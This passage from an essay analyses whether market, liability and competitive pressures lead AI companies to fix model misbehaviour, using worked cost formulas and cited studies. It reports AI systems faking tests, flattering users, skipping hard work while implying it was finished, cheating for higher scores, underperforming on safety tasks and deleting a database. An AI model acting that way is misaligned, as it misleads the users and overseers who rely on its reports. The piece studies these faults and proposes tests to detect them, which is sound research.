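Nine cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially since the conditions tend to occur together. The list also overrepresents faults that somebody noticed, because unnoticed faults rarely become cases.

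Comparisons within one product are more informative because the vendor and users are the same. OpenAI withdrew its April update within days but kept the March version, which flattered users less, as the default until August. But the March version also had technical gains that OpenAI wanted to keep.

### What a fix is worth

A simple account of the incentive adds up what a fix saves and subtracts what it costs:

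$$G = C + R + L - V - F$$

$G$ is the company's gain from the fix. $C$ is the revenue it would otherwise lose to churn, $R$ is the refunds and repairs it avoids, and $L$ is the legal liability it avoids. $V$ is the revenue the misbehavior brought in, and $F$ is the cost of the fix.

Suppose a chatbot has a million subscribers who pay $20 a month, and the company expects a year of payments from each, or $240. If a misbehavior drives away 1% of them, the company loses $2.4 million. If the same behavior persuades another 2% to stay who would have left, it brings in $4.8 million. Let repairs cost $0.3 million, expected liability $0.1 million and the fix $0.5 million. Then

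$$G = 2.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 - 4.8 - 0.5 = -2.5$$

so the fix would cost the company $2.5 million overall. If the behavior attracted nobody, as with a deleted database, the same fix would gain it $2.3 million.

A company rarely sees $C$ and $V$ separately. An A/B test would show only that 1% more subscribers stayed, worth $2.4 million, and the product team could reasonably conclude that the new version was better. A short test can be even more misleading if it misses a later loss of trust, as OpenAI's test of its April update may have done.

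### Quality that buyers cannot see

The calculation assumes that customers who would object to a behavior know about it. "The Market for 'Lemons'", economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, analyzes what happens when they don't. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only for average quality, so owners of good cars stop selling, and average quality falls.

The same could happen with coding agents. Suppose an honest agent is worth $40 a month to a customer and one that fakes tests is worth $10. If half the agents on sale are honest and customers can't tell which, they will pay about $25. A vendor that spends $30 a month per customer to supply an honest agent loses money at that price and stops supplying one. Customers then learn to expect agents that fake tests and pay no more than $10.

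Akerlof also discussed remedies, including guarantees and brand names. Unlike used-car buyers, software subscribers also decide every month whether to keep paying, so a team whose programs keep breaking can leave and tell others why.

Advice is harder to judge, even after a customer has used it. Someone who received flattering advice about a quarrel never finds out how honest advice would have worked. Labeling a reply as AI-written may not help much. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person, and the flattery had much the same effect on both groups. A label stating how often a chatbot sides with users who are in the wrong might work better, but nobody seems to have tested one.

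If buyers distrust all AI systems because they can't tell which are reliable, a vendor that could prove its own was would have a lot to gain. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that distrust is the main barrier to wider adoption, according to openparliament.ca. The rapid growth of OpenAI and Cursor suggests that many customers buy anyway.

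### Harm to people outside the sale

Even perfectly informed customers have little reason to leave over harm to others, which economists call a negative externality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

Liability can make the company count some of that harm as its own cost. If the chatbot in the earlier example also does $10 million of harm to outsiders, the $0.1 million of liability in the calculation means victims recover 1% of their losses. They would have to recover 26% for the fix to break even.

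A company's incentive to fix a misbehavior also depends on the legal standard. A company that takes reasonable care owes nothing under negligence but can still owe damages under strict liability. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that negligence only encourages developers to adopt well-established precautions, while strict liability also encourages them to find new ones. For example, a new safeguard might cost $1 million and prevent $3 million of harm. A developer liable for that harm would save $2 million by building the safeguard, but a developer that owes nothing if it follows standard practice would have no financial reason to build it.

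Neither standard can make a company pay more than it has. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) points out that AI firms therefore have no financial reason to keep adding precautions against harm that exceeds what they could pay. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposes most AI regulation, agrees. Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes his example of a cyberattack that uses an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage when the company is worth $800 billion.

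Weil proposes charging companies for near misses. In his example, an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from that risk was $2 billion, so Weil would add $20 million in punitive damages for each victim. He acknowledges two large obstacles: courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they dislike awards that are a high multiple of the actual harm (here, 200 times). A jury would also need an estimate of the catastrophic risk, which nobody can currently make with much confidence.

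The Hugging Face break-in looks like a candidate for this treatment, since the damage was modest but, judging by the agents' abilities, could have been worse. But Hugging Face would first have to sue. Weil also notes that some harms, such as political disinformation, give nobody a legal claim.

### Would competition reward alignment?

*Different senses of alignment by default* describes the view, held by some writers, that ordinary market incentives to sell safe and useful products will keep dangerously misaligned systems from being released.

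The most detailed economic support comes from *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), which models a market where one provider's AI serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. Bad answers cost a firm money through lost reputation or penalties. Both the firms and the provider can pay for more safety training.

In this model, competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because a safer bot also wins sales from rivals. For example, if two firms sell moderately similar services, each at a cost of 0.5 per sale in the model's units, Tsoy's formula gives each a profit of 0.040. If one firm reduces its cost to 0.4 by preventing mistakes, its profit rises to 0.064 and its rival's falls to 0.035, a loss equal to about a fifth of the first firm's gain.

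A model provider may spend too little on fixing misbehavior, because the firms that build products on its model keep part of the benefit. That could apply to Anthropic when Cursor sells an agent that runs on Claude, though Anthropic also sells its own coding agent and loses customers directly if that one misbehaves.

Tsoy assumes that accidents always cost the firm money and that more safety training never makes the model less useful. In the earlier formula, this means $V$ is zero. These assumptions fit invented policies much better than flattery. He also leaves out catastrophic risks.

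*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) argues that no single model needs to share the user's goals, provided that some weighted mix of the available models' goals comes close to them. Users can then get much of the benefit of an aligned model from competition among misaligned ones. That condition is plausible when developers err in different directions, but it fails if they all err in the same one. Conlon and Schwardmann found that their ordinary chatbot, which favored the user's leaning, was about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models. A simple average of those models would therefore probably still favor the user's leaning, though some weighted mix might not.

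In the same comparison, Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear trend toward more flattery in newer models, although companies could easily build more flattering ones. So competition hasn't clearly made models more flattering, but it hasn't eliminated flattery either.

Skeptics worry more about the pressure to release quickly. A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) calls the result a race to the bottom and proposes mandatory insurance against catastrophic risks. Insurers would set minimum precautions, and unlike developers, they don't have to choose between spending on safety and on the next model.

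OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a leading developer will sometimes accept a delay. OpenAI had another strong model on sale at the time, so the decision is weak evidence of what it would do if it were behind its competitors.

Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, replies that the alternative to a market may be worse, because developers who sell to the public face incentives that can reduce some of the most serious risks. Those incentives would be missing, he argues, if AI were built in secret for a strategic purpose. The 2026 break-ins partly support him, because they happened in training and testing, where no customer could see them. But the companies involved were also selling to the public, so having customers did not prevent the break-ins.

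### Other explanations for the fixes

Companies may also fix faults for reasons other than lost sales. If staff conviction were enough, they would give up revenue to fix faults that were costing them nothing. OpenAI did something like this in 2021. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its employees had argued over whether to let Replika, a companion app, use its models, given how attached some users became to the app. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

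By October 2025, under much stronger competition, OpenAI was planning to allow erotic conversations for adult ChatGPT users. Its staff had failed to stop the flattering update that April. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that gives in to safety-minded stakeholders up to a certain cost, which fits both episodes. In the invented example, staff would have to persuade the company that the fix was worth $2.5 million for its own sake.

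One case offers unusually good evidence that press attention leads companies to fix misbehavior. Railway told one customer that a wrongly deleted storage volume was gone for good. After the same thing happened to PocketOS and Jer Crane's post about it spread around the world, Railway recovered the data and added a 48-hour delay. The comparison is imperfect because a second accident is also a stronger warning than a first. Publicity is also hard to separate from market pressure, since other customers learn from it about a fault they might otherwise discover only when it harmed them.

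Regulation doesn't explain the early fixes well, because Cursor, Replit and OpenAI all acted in 2025 within hours or days of public complaints, before any regulator stepped in. Regulation probably explains more of what OpenAI promised Australia in 2026. Companies may also act early to avoid future rules, but that motive is almost impossible to check from outside.

*Why AI safety should be for profit* argues that companies invest in safety only after financial, legal or reputational damage, but Anthropic has done so without waiting for such damage. It developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, before it sold a chatbot, and it found test faking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet by examining training records before release.

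But a company can have a test for a fault without fixing it. Cheng and colleagues studied 11 models, including Claude models, and found that on average they endorsed users' actions far more often than people did. OpenAI was already developing its own sycophancy tests, using a method from safety research, when the April update went wrong. The public failure made that work urgent, and OpenAI decided to speed it up.

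Researchers could distinguish between these explanations much better with internal records than with public ones. If a company kept a list of known faults with the date it discovered each one, researchers could compare how quickly it fixed faults that drew complaints, faults that drew press coverage, and equally serious faults that drew neither.

### Fixes that reach only what customers see

A fix can end complaints without removing the tendency that caused them. Suppose an agent fakes 10 of every 1,000 tasks and customers discover eight. If the company trains the agent on those complaints, the complaints might stop because the agent no longer produces the eight obvious fakes but continues with the other two, or because it learns to make all 10 harder to spot.

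The way companies choose models can have the same effect. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) points out that developers prefer training methods whose models behave well in use. A model that exploits its graders in training can still be chosen as long as the habit doesn't show up in the product.

The post is mostly about Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects. The models often skipped the trickier parts and then gave the impression that they had finished. When asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted that they had not. This is one researcher's experience with unusually hard work, so it can't be used to estimate a failure rate for ordinary customers.

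The post gives about a 70% chance that this behavior will be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it will be virtually gone. But it rates similar misbehavior as very likely to persist in work that even experts struggle to judge. According to the post, commercial incentives will probably fix the faults that are easy to notice and measure, but may not fix the rest.

Customers also pay for work that is hard to check, such as legal strategy and scientific research, and AI companies need it for their own research. According to the post, this demand will help, but companies can collect enough good examples for the tasks that matter most to them, and that might not improve the model's work on anything else, including safety research. In November 2026, Redwood Research noted that OpenAI had observed its Astra model consistently doing worse on safety and alignment tasks than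 on capabilities tasks. That fits the prediction, although safety tasks may be harder or rarer in training.

So far, people have usually been able to tell when a model misbehaves. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that this makes the current problem relatively easy, because a developer who can recognize a fault in a transcript can keep changing the training until it disappears. That method stops working once a system's output is too complex for its overseers to judge. Sales won't necessarily show whether a system is aligned. Ball told 80,000 Hours that in a world with a valuable AI industry, it would be very hard to tell whether alignment had been solved. He is fairly relaxed about this and expects people to muddle through.

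To test whether a fix removed an agent's tendency to fake work or only taught it where it would get caught, researchers can give it tasks that seem uncheckable but have a known answer, such as a large data analysis with a planted error. Suppose an agent used to fake 30% of its work and, after a fix, fakes 2% of the work that customers can check. It should fake about one in 50 of the disguised tasks if the tendency is gone, but about 15 in 50 if the fix was narrow. Anthropic's published tests may already show a narrow fix, since Opus 4.6 faked nothing on the familiar kind of solvable problem but still cheated on half of the impossible tasks when nobody told it not to.

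Testing the model outside the product would also help. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune that problems like sycophancy are a side effect of how companies train models to be helpful, so a better system prompt may only cover them up. If the flattery returns when researchers remove the prompt, the model is still sycophantic even though the company has fixed the product.

Another test is to change how much the model gains by cheating. Redwood Research reported in November 2026 that recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, appear to cheat because it raises their score. A model that no longer tends to cheat should behave the same whether or not a task mentions a score. The result would be most convincing if outsiders wrote the tasks after training had finished, so that the company could not have trained the model for them.
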